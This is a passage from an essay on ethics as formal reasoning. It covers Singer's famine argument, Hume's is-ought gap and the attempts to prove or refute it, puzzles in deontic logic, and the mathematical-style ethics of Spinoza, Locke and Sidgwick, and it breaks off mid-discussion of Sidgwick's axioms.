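# Ethics as Formal Reasoning: Moral Deduction, Extreme Conclusions and the Role of Intuition

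## Valid arguments with unwelcome conclusions

Some philosophers have wanted moral arguments to work like geometric proofs, with a few explicit premises, valid steps, and a conclusion about what people ought to do. But moral premises need support, and it is unclear where that support could come from. Arguments from premises nearly everyone accepts also sometimes reach conclusions that hardly anyone believes. The standard example is the argument about famine relief that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972.

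### The vocabulary

An *axiom* is a statement that an argument uses but does not derive from anything else. "Pain is bad" is an axiom of any argument that uses it without giving a reason for it. An axiom can be uncertain or even false.

The premises of an argument are the statements meant to support its conclusion, and the argument is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are. *forallx*, a logic textbook by Thomas-Bolduc and Zach, gives a valid argument with a ridiculous conclusion: oranges are either fruit or musical instruments; oranges are not fruit; therefore oranges are musical instruments. A *sound* argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example: in some states no felon may vote, and some professional athletes in those states are felons, so some professional athletes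 there may not vote.

A critic can attack an argument by showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Thomas-Bolduc and Zach remark that logic helps only with the second. A successful attack does not show that the conclusion is false, since bad arguments can have true conclusions.

A *moral principle* is a general claim meant to cover many cases, such as "breaking a promise is wrong". A *case judgement* is a verdict on one described situation, such as that Anna, who promised to drive her neighbour to hospital, ought not to stay at home and watch television. Either kind of claim can be an *intuition*, a moral claim that seems true when one considers it and that one has not inferred from other claims. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) gives the example of torturing a cat, which one judges at once to be wrong without consulting any other belief.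 Definitions vary slightly. *Ethical Intuitionism* defines an intuition as the state of something's seeming true before any reasoning, which is not yet a judgement. Whether intuitions are evidence of anything is a separate and contested question.

Last, an *extreme conclusion* is one that departs far from what most people believe or do, whether or not it is true. The philosopher R. M. Hare, for example, reached one from the principle that we should treat others as we are glad that others treated us. Most people are glad that their parents had them, so Hare concluded, as McMahan recounts, that remaining childless is generally wrong.

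### Singer's argument

In November 1971 a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million, and the aid from all sources so far at about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous donors, had given £14.75 million. Its share of the unrecoverable costs of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million. Singer thought that the people of rich countries were doing something wrong, and that he could show it from premises they already held. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

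1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it.
3. By giving money to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Therefore people in rich countries ought to give money to famine relief.

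The argument is valid. Singer does not defend the badness of starvation at all; readers who disagree, he writes, "need read no further". It is an axiom in the strict sense. The claim about giving is largely a matter of fact, and an up-to-date version of it appears in *Peter Singer’s ‘Famine, Affluence, and Morality’*, a study guide on the website utilitarianism.net, which puts the price of saving a child's life through the most effective charities at a few thousand dollars. Most of the philosophical weight rests on statement 2, the rescue principle. (The guide uses that name for a weaker version, which Singer also offers, but it suits both.)

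Singer counts a sacrifice as "comparable" if it means causing something else about as bad, failing to promote a good of about the same size, or doing something wrong in itself. Singer is a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the balance of happiness over misery they produce, but the last condition opens his argument to people who are not. A reader who thinks theft is wrong in itself, for example, can accept the rescue principle without having to steal to help the refugees.

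Singer illustrates the principle with the example of someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. The walker ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. Almost everyone shares this judgement about the case, and the principle explains it.

The principle also applies far beyond the pond, because it makes no exception for distance or for the presence of other people who could help. A child ten yards away and a stranger ten thousand miles away have the same claim on help, provided that help can reach them both. In Singer's example, the walker is no less obliged to go into the pond if other people are standing round it doing nothing.

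A more respectable version of the appeal to numbers has two premises. If everyone as well off as I am gave £5, the refugees would have what they need, and nothing obliges me to do more than other people in the same position. It concludes that I need give only £5. Singer accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. They show only that I would owe no more than £5 if everyone gave £5, and not everyone will. His objection is purely logical, though the argument looks good until someone points out the missing condition.

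Singer's own conclusion is extreme because his rescue principle applies repeatedly. After someone gives £100, it applies to the next £100, and the one after that, because each gift would still prevent something much worse than the giver's loss. This stops only at what Singer calls the level of marginal utility, where giving more would cause the giver and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. By then, he says, the giver would be living in very nearly the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. The principle covers time as well as money, and Singer accepts that in present conditions we ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering. He also accepts that it is wrong to buy clothes to look well dressed when the money could go to famine relief, and that giving the money instead is a duty. His society regarded such gifts as charity, good to make but not wrong to withhold,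 and he thinks it drew the line between duty and charity in the wrong place.

Singer offered a weaker principle for readers who balk at this. It differs in two words or so. We ought to prevent something *very* bad when we can do it without sacrificing anything *morally significant*. Under the strong principle a giver may stop only when the loss is comparable to the evil prevented. Under the weak one a giver may stop as soon as the loss matters morally at all, and reducing one's family to a refugee's standard of living plainly does. So the weak principle need not lead to the level of marginal utility. Singer thought it would still require so much giving that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. (He believed the strong version was the correct one, and used the weak one to show how little he needed.)

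The weak principle also has a problem with repetition. The utilitarianism.net guide points out that giving up one second of your life is trivial, and so is giving up the next, but enough of those seconds make a lifetime. The guide suggests asking whether a sacrifice belongs to a pattern that adds up to something significant. On that reading, people may keep most of their time and money for the projects that matter most to them, but they still owe far more than nearly anyone gives.

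It is harder to say what counts as "morally significant". The philosopher John Arthur pressed this point, and Singer conceded in a later postscript that a person could consider dressing fashionably morally significant "without being obviously irrational", and would then owe very little. Singer concluded that the weak principle, which he had called "surely undeniable", is "too weak" because it makes the duty so easy to avoid. How much the principle demands depends on what each reader considers trivial.

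The pond supports either principle less than it first appears to, because many more modest principles also tell the walker to wade in, such as one that requires rescue only when the sacrifice is small and the occasion rare. Course notes from Pomona College conclude that the pond does not prove the strong principle but does refute the weak one, since one should obviously save the child even if it means breaking a lunch date or taking a boat. But the weak principle only covers cases where nothing morally significant is at stake. It doesn't apply when a promise is at stake, so it may be incomplete, but the example doesn't show that it is false. Harman (2015), in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics*, reads Singer as arguing from one specific ethical claim, about the pond, to another. On this reading, the argument depends less on the general principle and more on whether the two cases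 really are alike.

### The same logic in reverse

Thomas-Bolduc and Zach give three statements about a wild animal park: it has at least four giraffes, it has no more than two Martians, and every giraffe there is a Martian. Any two could be true together, but all three could not. Statements that cannot all be true form an *inconsistent set*, though each may look plausible alone. The premises of a valid argument always form such a set when combined with the denial of its conclusion. For Singer's argument, the set has four statements, at least one of which must be false.

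| Statement to drop | What the other three entail |
|---|---|
| People in rich countries have no duty to give to famine relief | They do have that duty |
| Giving prevents suffering and death at no comparable cost | Giving fails to prevent them, or costs something comparable |
| The strong rescue principle | We may sometimes let a bad thing happen that we could prevent at no comparable cost |
| Suffering and death from want are bad | They are not bad |

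Each row is as valid as Singer's own argument. Singer drops the claim that we have no duty to give. He keeps his premises and accepts their conclusion, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Hardly anyone drops the claim that starvation is bad. A sceptic about foreign aid may drop the claim that giving works. Singer considers one such objection, that relief without population control merely postpones starvation. He answers that the money should then go to population control, so people would still have to give as much.

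Most of the dispute is over the rescue principle. Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, uses Singer's own method against the principle, constructing a case with many drowning children that is meant to show that common-sense morality contradicts it. The guide describes a similar case, an endless line of ponds with a child in each. A person who never took a day off from rescuing the children would have no other life, and it no longer seems so clear that taking a day off is wrong.

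In *modus ponens*, we accept that the conclusion is true if the premises are, accept the premises, and infer the conclusion. In *modus tollens*, we accept the same conditional but reject the conclusion, and infer that at least one premise is false. Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, points out that the parties usually agree about the conditional and that either argument can be rewritten in the form of the other, so the logical form favours neither side. Assigning probabilities doesn't settle the dispute either. If the premises taken together have a probability of 0.9, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9, but someone who starts out 0.9 sure that the conclusion is false must be at least 0.9 sure that some premise is false. Logic rules out holding both opinions at once, but it doesn't determine which one to give up.

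The web essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* traces the practice of reversing an argument, or rejecting a premise because the conclusion is unacceptable, to G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had a hand than he was of any premise in an argument that he could not know it. The essay also reports an exchange that suggests reversal may not be the cautious option. Suppose you would pay $3 to clean one oil-soaked bird in front of you. Consistency seems to require that you pay at least as much for thousands of birds far away. But if you would pay nothing for the distant birds, you could be just as consistent by keeping your $3 and leaving the near one in its oil. The pond and famine cases can be made consistent in the same two ways, either by helping the famine victims or by walking past the child in the pond.

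The guide holds that someone who finds Singer's conclusion incredible cannot simply reject it, but must show that a premise is false. Timmerman, who rejects the argument, agrees that an appearance of absurdity does not refute it. Williamson is more lenient and allows that someone with grounds for denying a conclusion may reasonably suspect that an innocent-looking premise is false. The two positions are close, because denying the conclusion of a valid argument does imply that at least one premise is false, which justifies the suspicion. But it does not show which premise is false, and until somebody identifies it, the critic has no principle to replace Singer's and no account of why the walker must wade in to save the child.

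People who share a general theory can still disagree about whether to accept its unwelcome conclusions. Tedesco's *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* (2011) compares Shelly Kagan and Brad Hooker, both consequentialists, who assess conduct ultimately by its results. Kagan accepts the enormous demands that follow from always having to produce the best outcome, while Hooker treats them as a reason to revise the theory. Tedesco uses a case from David Sobel to show that calling a theory too demanding is not neutral. Sally will die unless Joe gives her one of his two good kidneys. Requiring Joe to give it up is hard on him, but letting him keep it is much harder on Sally. Anyone who complains only on Joe's behalf has already assumed that the burdens a morality imposes matter more than those it allows, which is the point in dispute. Kagan's side, in turn, assumes that this distinction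 needs a defence before anyone may rely on it.

Mathematicians also have to choose between accepting an argument's conclusion and rejecting one of its premises. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who compares two arguments. Suppose the square of some fraction p/q is 2. Then p² = 2q². The number of times 2 divides p² is even, and the number of times it divides 2q² is odd, so some whole number is both even and odd. Everyone takes this to show that there is no such fraction. Now suppose the square of some number i is −1. It cannot be positive or negative, because its square would be positive, and it cannot be zero. Here mathematicians kept i and gave up the belief that every number is positive, negative or zero. A beginner could not tell from the surface of the two arguments when to reject the supposed number and when to give up a belief about numbers instead.

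Still, many mathematical arguments are hard to reverse by rejecting the conclusion and then denying a premise. Williamson notes that when each premise is proved from generally accepted axioms, a person cannot escape the conclusion just by disliking it. Philosophers seldom have such axioms, so much depends on whether reason alone can establish any moral premises firmly enough that anyone who denied their consequences would be making a mistake.

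Philosophers disagree about what an extreme conclusion shows about the argument that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) holds that a moral theory can be overturned when its implications "do not sit well with us on due reflection". Singer expected this response. He wrote that his conclusion "must stand, however strange it appears", unless someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the reasoning. To those who thought it too far out of line to be right, he quoted Thomas Aquinas, who held in the thirteenth century that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor. Singer saw the gap between his conclusion and common practice as a criticism of the practice that people should act on, while most philosophers who have read him see it as a criticism of the argument. This leaves open what would justify either reading.

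## What logic can do with the word "ought"

One obvious way to try to establish a moral premise by reason alone is to deduce it from undisputed facts. The Scottish philosopher David Hume doubted that anyone had managed this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he complained that writers on morality begin with proofs of God's existence or remarks about human affairs, stated with "is" and "is not", and then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". He wanted to know "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are quite unlike it.

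Later philosophers drew from the passage a thesis they call Hume's Law. It holds that purely descriptive premises never entail a *normative* conclusion, one about what ought to be or what people may do. Hume's own purpose was probably narrower. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads him as trying to show that nobody can prove moral truths. A provable truth must either be self-evident or follow from something self-evident. Hume thought he had already ruled out substantive self-evident moral truths, and he added the remark about "ought" to rule out deriving moral truths from other self-evident truths.

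Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, points out that "God commands me to do this" does not entail "I ought to do this". The argument also needs the premise that I ought to do whatever God commands, which looks like a moral principle. This was an instance of a general rule in the logic of Hume's day that a conclusion could not contain a term missing from the premises. That logic dealt mostly with syllogisms such as "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal".

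### Prior's dilemma

Modern logic has no such rule. From any statement A, one may validly infer "A or B", whatever B happens to be. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior used this fact against Hume's Law, which he had defended in a book eleven years earlier. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by Gillian Russell, reduces Prior's case to two arguments. The first has one premise:

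- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The second has two:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Therefore all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. If the either/or sentence is normative, the first argument goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. If it is not normative, the second argument goes from only descriptive premises to a plainly normative conclusion. Hume's Law seems to fail either way.

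Nobody could use these arguments to find out what to do. The first has the premise that tea-drinking is common and the second that it is not, so a person who reaches the either/or sentence by the first argument cannot then use the second without contradicting themselves. But Hume's Law is a claim about every valid argument, so even a counterexample with no practical use refutes it, and its defenders had to restate it.

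### Three repairs

In 1989, Pigden observed that Prior's first argument works equally well if it ends "or else all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", even though English tea-drinking has nothing to do with hedgehogs. He therefore proposed a weaker version of the old rule about terms. If a word occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid.

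To prove this, suppose that replacing "hedgehog" with "teapot" in the conclusion made a valid argument invalid. Then the premises could be true while the new conclusion was false. But "hedgehog" does not occur in the premises, so we can let it mean *teapot* without affecting them. The original argument would then have true premises and a false conclusion, so it was never valid. The same reasoning applies to "ought". In Prior's first argument, "ought" occurs only in the conclusion, so replacing it would not affect the argument's validity. In his second, "ought" also occurs in a premise, and the argument's validity depends on it.

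This proof works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog", not a logical word like "or", whose meaning logicians hold fixed. Pigden therefore denies that "ought" has any logic of its own. Gerhard Schurz, in a 1997 book, allowed that it might. He proved, roughly, that when "ought" occurs in the conclusion but not in the premises, we can replace whatever the conclusion describes as obligatory without making the argument invalid. In Pigden's illustration, premises that yielded a duty to smite the godless would also yield a duty to smite the godly, so an "ought" of that kind cannot guide anyone. Schurz's result does not cover logics with certain principles linking what ought to be to what is. It also requires a list, drawn up beforehand, of which expressions are normative, and people who argue about Hume's Law often disagree about what belongs on that list.

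Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021) does without the list. Its proof uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Some of these worlds count as ideal, and "it ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world. Anna, who promised to drive her neighbour to hospital, ought to drive him if she does so in every ideal world. If we leave the worlds themselves and the choice of actual world unchanged, but count as ideal some worlds in which she stays at home and watches television, "Anna ought to drive her neighbour" becomes false. "Anna made a promise" remains true because no fact has changed.

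Russell counts a sentence as normative if such a shift in the ideals can turn it from true to false, regardless of its vocabulary. "Either Anna ought to go or it is not the case that she ought to go" contains "ought" twice but is not normative, because it is true whatever the ideals are.

Her theorem concerns arguments whose premises, taken together, are not normative but whose conclusion is. The premises do not entail the conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true after every shift of ideals. (A model specifies the worlds, the facts in each, and which worlds are ideal.) To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model where the premises are true but the conclusion is false after some shift of ideals. Because the premises are not normative, they are still true after that shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises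 and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Prior's either/or sentence is normative by this test. If tea-drinking is rare in England and New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world, the sentence is true, but it becomes false if we shift to ideals under which they live. In Prior's first argument, the premise is that tea-drinking is common. Given that premise, the either/or sentence is true under any ideals, so the argument falls under the "unless" clause. In the second argument, the premises together are normative, because the same shift of ideals makes one of them false. Deriving a normative conclusion from normative premises does not violate Hume's Law.

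The "unless" clause also deals with a harder case. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, "Smith cannot do it" entails "it is not the case that Smith ought to do it", as George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964, so a factual premise can rule out a duty. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, raised a related objection to an earlier proof that lacked the clause, namely that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell's model makes both inferences valid because the ideal worlds are all possible worlds. Whichever worlds we choose as ideal, something impossible happens in none of them and something necessary happens in all of them.

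The exemption covers every valid argument from non-normative premises, because such premises stay true under any change of ideals, and so their conclusion does too. The theorem therefore does not rule out valid arguments from "is" to "ought". It shows that their conclusions hold, given the facts, under every choice of ideals, and so cannot support one choice over another. That seems to be most of what people wanted from Hume's Law.

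The proof of Hume's Law does not show that moral claims are expressions of feeling, neither true nor false, though some philosophers have taken the law as evidence for that view. Russell uses the same general theorem to prove that claims about particular things do not entail universal ones, and that claims about the past do not entail claims about the future, with similar exceptions. Nobody infers from this that claims about the future lack a truth-value, Pigden remarks, so nobody should infer from Hume's Law that moral claims lack one.

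### Searle's promise

The theorem also leaves room for definitions. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by its form, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. It becomes valid when we add that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. Perhaps other definitions lead from "is" to "ought". Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, thought that the definition of a promise did:

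1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. In saying so, he made Smith a promise.
3. By promising, he took on an obligation to pay.
4. He therefore has an obligation to pay.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle added premises to make each step follow, and claimed that none of these premises was moral. The second statement follows from the first if Jones was speaking English, in earnest, sober, and not acting in a play. A promise is by definition an act of placing oneself under an obligation. Other things being equal, someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under one and ought to do what it requires.

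James and Judith Thomson objected to the phrase "other things being equal". It means that no rival duty, such as a duty to use the same money to save a relative from destitution, outweighs the promise, and that looks like a moral claim. Searle had anticipated this objection and replied that if nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, nobody has to evaluate anything. He also replied that the qualification can be moved into the conclusion, because "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still a moral claim. I find this second reply stronger in form because it does not depend on the first.

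R. M. Hare's objection, that the supposed definitions conceal a moral principle, is harder to meet. Pigden develops it using William Godwin's 1793 argument that promises create no duties. Godwin reasoned that if what I promised is just, I ought to do it anyway, and if it is unjust, I ought not to do it. His view is eccentric, but he plainly knew what a promise was. If someone can deny that promises bind without misunderstanding the word "promise", then "promises bind" is not true by definition.

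Duelling, which few people now defend, illustrates the same point. The Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting against English liberties, and Wellington challenged him. By the rules of duelling, Winchilsea ought to have fought or apologised. It does not follow that he had a moral duty to do either, and someone could know the rules perfectly well and still reject duelling. In the same way, Jones's words entail that he ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. To conclude that Jones has a moral duty to pay, Searle needs the further premise that people morally ought to do what those rules require.

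Searle replied that asking "ought one to keep one's promises?" from within the institution is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He also argued, against examples like the duel, that obligations require consent, which Winchilsea never gave. Pigden answers with Orestes, who in Greek legend is obliged both to avenge his father and to spare his mother, the killer. Orestes consented to neither duty, yet the story still makes sense.

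Under Russell's test, we can hold fixed everything Jones said and did, and choose ideal worlds in which he keeps the money. The report of his words is then still true but "Jones ought to pay" is false, so the second does not follow from the first by logic alone. If Searle adds a premise that rules out such ideals, the argument is valid, and the remaining dispute is whether that premise is a definition or a moral principle. On Pigden's reading, Hume was on Searle's side of this dispute, because he thought it true by definition that a virtue is a trait that pleases a suitably placed observer.

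### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic, the study of "ought", "may" and "must not", starts with moral claims already in hand and asks what follows from them. The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright launched it in its modern form in 1951. The version that most logicians take as their reference point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. Its distinctive principles are these:

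- If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- If it ought to be that p, then it is not the case that it ought to be that not-p.
- If p is a theorem of the logic, then so is "it ought to be that p".

In terms of possible worlds, O(p) means that p holds in every acceptable world. There is always at least one acceptable world. Something is permissible if it holds in at least one acceptable world, and forbidden if it holds in none.

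Each principle has critics. The third makes it obligatory that it either rain or not rain, even in a universe with nobody to have obligations. The second rules out conflicts of duty, though people do promise one friend to come and another to stay away. Deleting the second principle doesn't solve the problem, because under the other two, one pair of conflicting promises would make everything obligatory, including murder. Suppose both O(p) and O(not-p). It is a theorem that p implies "if not-p, then q", for any q, so the remaining principles yield O(if not-p, then q), and then O(q).

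Alf Ross published a puzzle in 1941 that involves only one duty. Suppose you ought to post a letter. It is a theorem that "you post it" implies "you post it or you burn it". The implication therefore ought to hold, by the third principle, and it follows by the first that you ought to post the letter or burn it. You can apparently fulfil this second duty by burning the letter. The step from "post" to "post or burn" is the one Prior used in his example about tea-drinkers.

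Defenders of the logic reply that the original duty still holds. Someone who burns the letter satisfies the weaker statement but violates the stronger one, and the weaker one sounds odd only because nobody who knew the stronger would say it. This reply seems right about the letter but is less convincing about Prior's Good Samaritan. Suppose it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed. Jones can help a robbed Smith only if Smith has been robbed, so by the same reasoning it ought to be that Smith has been robbed. Some logicians reject the rule that whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. Others keep the rule and argue that the example is formalised wrongly, since Jones's duty to help arises only if there has been a robbery.

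### Duties for people who fail in their duties

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about "if" that persuaded nearly everyone in the field that the standard system was too simple. It has four sentences, where *g* stands for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming":

| Sentence | In the standard system | With a conditional "ought" |
|---|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O(g) | O(g) |
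| It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them | O(if g, then t) | O(t, given g) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | If not-g, then O(not-t) | O(not-t, given not-g) |
| He does not go | not-g | not-g |

The four sentences are compatible and describe an ordinary situation, but they are inconsistent in the standard system. The first two imply O(t), that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply O(not-t), that he ought not to tell them. By the second principle, O(t) and O(not-t) cannot both be true.

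The fault may lie in treating the two "if" sentences differently, but treating them alike makes one of them redundant, even though each seemed to carry information of its own. If we write the third sentence as O(if not-g, then not-t), to match the second, it follows from the first alone. In any world where Jones goes, "if he does not go, then…" is automatically true, however it continues, so the same reasoning would prove that it ought to be that if he stays at home he burns their house down. If we instead write the second sentence as "if g, then O(t)", to match the third, it follows from the fact that he does not go.

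Like the duty in Chisholm's third sentence, many everyday duties apply only when another duty has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a duty to apologise on Saturday if you break a promise to help a friend on Friday. A logic that cannot express such duties cannot be used to work out what someone ought to do after doing wrong.

The usual repair is a conditional "ought". O(t, given g) is true if Jones tells his neighbours in all the best of the worlds where he goes, even if these are not the best worlds overall. Suppose it is best that he goes and tells them, second best that he stays at home and says nothing, worse that he turns up unannounced, and worst that he says he is coming and never arrives. The first three sentences are all true on that ranking, and the truth of the fourth depends only on which kind of world is actual,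 so the set is consistent. No sentence is redundant either, because changing the ranking or the facts can make any one of the four false while the other three stay true.

The contradiction disappears because we may no longer infer O(not-t) from the third sentence and the fact that Jones stays at home. But a conditional duty is of little use if we can never infer what to do from learning that its condition holds. Many logicians therefore allow the inference only when the condition is settled, for example when the last bus has gone and Jones can no longer get there.

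Others would allow us to infer an unconditional duty from a conditional one whenever the condition is true. James Forrester's 1984 example is a problem for this view. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose that Doe is going to kill her, though he could easily refrain. It would follow that he ought to kill her gently, but it is hard to see how his bad intentions could give him a duty to commit a gentle murder. Conditional duties also illustrate defeasible reasoning, since what Jones ought to do given one fact may change when another fact is added.

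### Commands and consequences

All of this assumes that statements about what ought to be are true or false. Validity is defined in terms of truth, and a command such as "post the letters" is neither true nor false. Yet if someone orders you to post all the letters, and this is one of them, an order to post this one seems to follow. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen asked how commands could have logical consequences. If moral claims are disguised commands, as some philosophers have thought, his question applies to all of ethics.

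A common answer separates issuing a norm from reporting one. "You may park here for an hour" grants permission when the right official says it, but when a passer-by says it, it is a report that can be true or false. Deontic logic can then be a logic of such reports. But this doesn't settle whether a set of rules that requires one thing and also requires another requires both together. That depends on how rules combine, which a logic of norms was meant to explain. In 2000, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took another approach, with a system that treats norms as rules for turning facts into obligations. These rules need not be true or false, but the system has trouble with sentences that put one norm inside another, such as "it is permissible that this be obligatory".

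Ernst Mally's formal system of 1926 failed, but it shows what a logic of "ought" can offer ethics. The system implies that whatever is obligatory is actually the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally accepted this reluctantly because the premises seemed faultless to him. Later logicians gave up his premises and kept the belief that people sometimes fail in their duties. The derivation showed that the premises and this belief cannot all be true, which nobody had noticed by looking at them. A similar analysis of Searle's argument revealed the premise about the rules of promising.

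Neither discovery shows which promises people ought to keep. A theorem of standard deontic logic is true in every model, whatever worlds count as ideal, so no theorem can show that people ought to keep promises rather than break them. Deducing that conclusion requires at least one premise from outside the logic. Philosophers have looked for such a premise in claims that seem self-evident and in what people commit themselves to merely by acting. Alan Gewirth thought he had proved from these commitments that people have human rights.

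## Self-evident moral axioms and the comparison with mathematics

Euclid's *Elements*, written around 300 BC, derives hundreds of theorems from definitions and a few assumptions. Many seventeenth-century philosophers took it as the model of secure knowledge, and some hoped to derive ethics in the same way. If nobody can deduce a first moral premise from facts, perhaps people can see without proof that one is true, as they see that a whole is greater than its part.

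### Spinoza's proofs

The Dutch philosopher Benedict de Spinoza followed the mathematical model most literally. His *Ethics* (1677) consists largely of numbered definitions, axioms and propositions, with proofs that end in "Q.E.D." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza* quotes Descartes's earlier explanation of this style's appeal. Descartes argued that if a reader denies a conclusion, the writer can point to the preceding statements that contain it, and even a stubborn reader has to agree.

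One of the shorter proofs concerns the foundation of virtue. With a definition that Spinoza leaves unmentioned at this point, it goes like this:

1. A person's virtue is his essence, so far as it gives him the power to do things that his own nature explains.
2. The essence of anything is its effort to go on existing.
3. A virtue that came before this effort would therefore be an essence that came before itself, which is absurd.

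The first step is a definition, and the second is a proposition from an earlier part of the book. Spinoza derives the proposition mainly from the claim that everything tries, as far as it can, to persist, which he supports with two others. One is that individual things express the power of God, or Nature. This goes back to the first part of the *Ethics*, where Spinoza defines a substance as what exists in itself and a mode as what exists in something else, and lays down as an axiom that everything exists in one of these two ways. The other is that only an outside cause can destroy a thing. Spinoza calls this self-evident, and the derivation ends there. He says that the definition of a thing affirms what the thing is and never denies it.

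Suicide looks like a counterexample. Spinoza replies that people who kill themselves always act under outside compulsion, as when someone twists a man's hand until his sword points at his own heart. Where nobody can see such a cause, he assumes a hidden one. But then no suicide could count against the claim, which starts to look like a decision about what to include in a person's "nature". His definition of virtue raises the same suspicion, because he says he means the same thing by "virtue" and "power". People who admire a woman for dying to save a stranger mean something else by "virtue", and the proof gives them no reason to change their minds.

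Later in the book Spinoza reaches an extreme conclusion. A free man, meaning one who lives by reason, would never deceive anyone, even to save his own life. If reason advised him to lie, it would advise everyone to lie, and people could then have no common laws, which Spinoza thinks absurd. That is a surprising result for an ethics founded on self-preservation. It depends on a step from what is reasonable for one man in mortal danger to what is reasonable for everybody, and Spinoza lists no axiom for that step. (It was not his only omission. When Charles Jarrett translated the first part into modern logic in 1978, he had to add fifteen axioms.)

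### Locke's demonstrations

John Locke also thought that people could prove moral truths with mathematical certainty. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he argued that this was possible because people put moral ideas together themselves. Gold has a hidden structure that a definition may miss, but the idea of theft contains only what people have put into it. Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay* quotes his best-known example, "Where there is no Property, there is no Injustice". Property is a right to something and injustice is the violation of such a right, so there can be no injustice where nobody has a right to anything. Locke said he was as certain of this as he was that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles.

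The argument is valid, but it only spells out what the two definitions imply. Two farmers who claim the same field can both accept the argument and still not know whose field it is. Someone who thinks it unjust for a teacher to mark one pupil more harshly than another may want a wider definition of injustice, under which Locke's proposition may well be false.

Locke himself called a proposition "trifling" if it merely repeats part of what a word means. His example of an instructive proposition was the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle is larger than either of the opposite interior angles, which follows from the definition of a triangle without being part of it. The young George Berkeley wrote in a notebook that by this rule Locke's moral demonstrations were trifling.

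Locke never produced the full system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy*, his friend William Molyneux pressed him for a treatise on morality in September 1693 and again that December. In 1696 Locke excused himself by saying that the Gospels already contained a perfect body of ethics. The treatise would have been hard to write. Locke held that moral rules bind people because God, their rightful superior, commands them, so he would have had to prove that people ought to obey God, and the definition of property does not help prove that.

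### Sidgwick's four tests

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* first appeared in 1874, was on his guard against trifling axioms. One of his examples was the maxim that we should give every man his own. If "his own" means what he ought to have, the maxim is that people ought to get what they ought to get. Sidgwick wanted axioms with some content, and he set four conditions for accepting a proposition as self-evident:

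1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, which should weed out mere habit, strong feeling and deference to authority.
3. It is consistent with everything else one accepts as self-evident.
4. Other competent people do not deny it.

Sidgwick included the last condition, even though the majority can be wrong, because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them has made a mistake. He held that each should stay neutral for the time being unless they have more reason to think the other is mistaken than that they are.

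"Keep your promises" fails the tests for an axiom. Thoughtful people hesitate and disagree over whether a promise still binds if the other party got it by lying, if he has since died, or if keeping it would now ruin the person who made it. One could write the exceptions into the rule, but the longer version no longer seems self-evident. Sidgwick tested the rules of ordinary morality in this way and found that nearly all of them failed.

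### The axioms and the road to utilitarianism

Three principles survived. The axiom of *justice* is that if an act is right for one person and wrong for another, there must be some difference between them or their circumstances besides their being two different people. The axiom of *prudence* is that a person should care equally about every part of his life. He may give less weight to next year's toothache because it may never come, but not merely because it is in the future.

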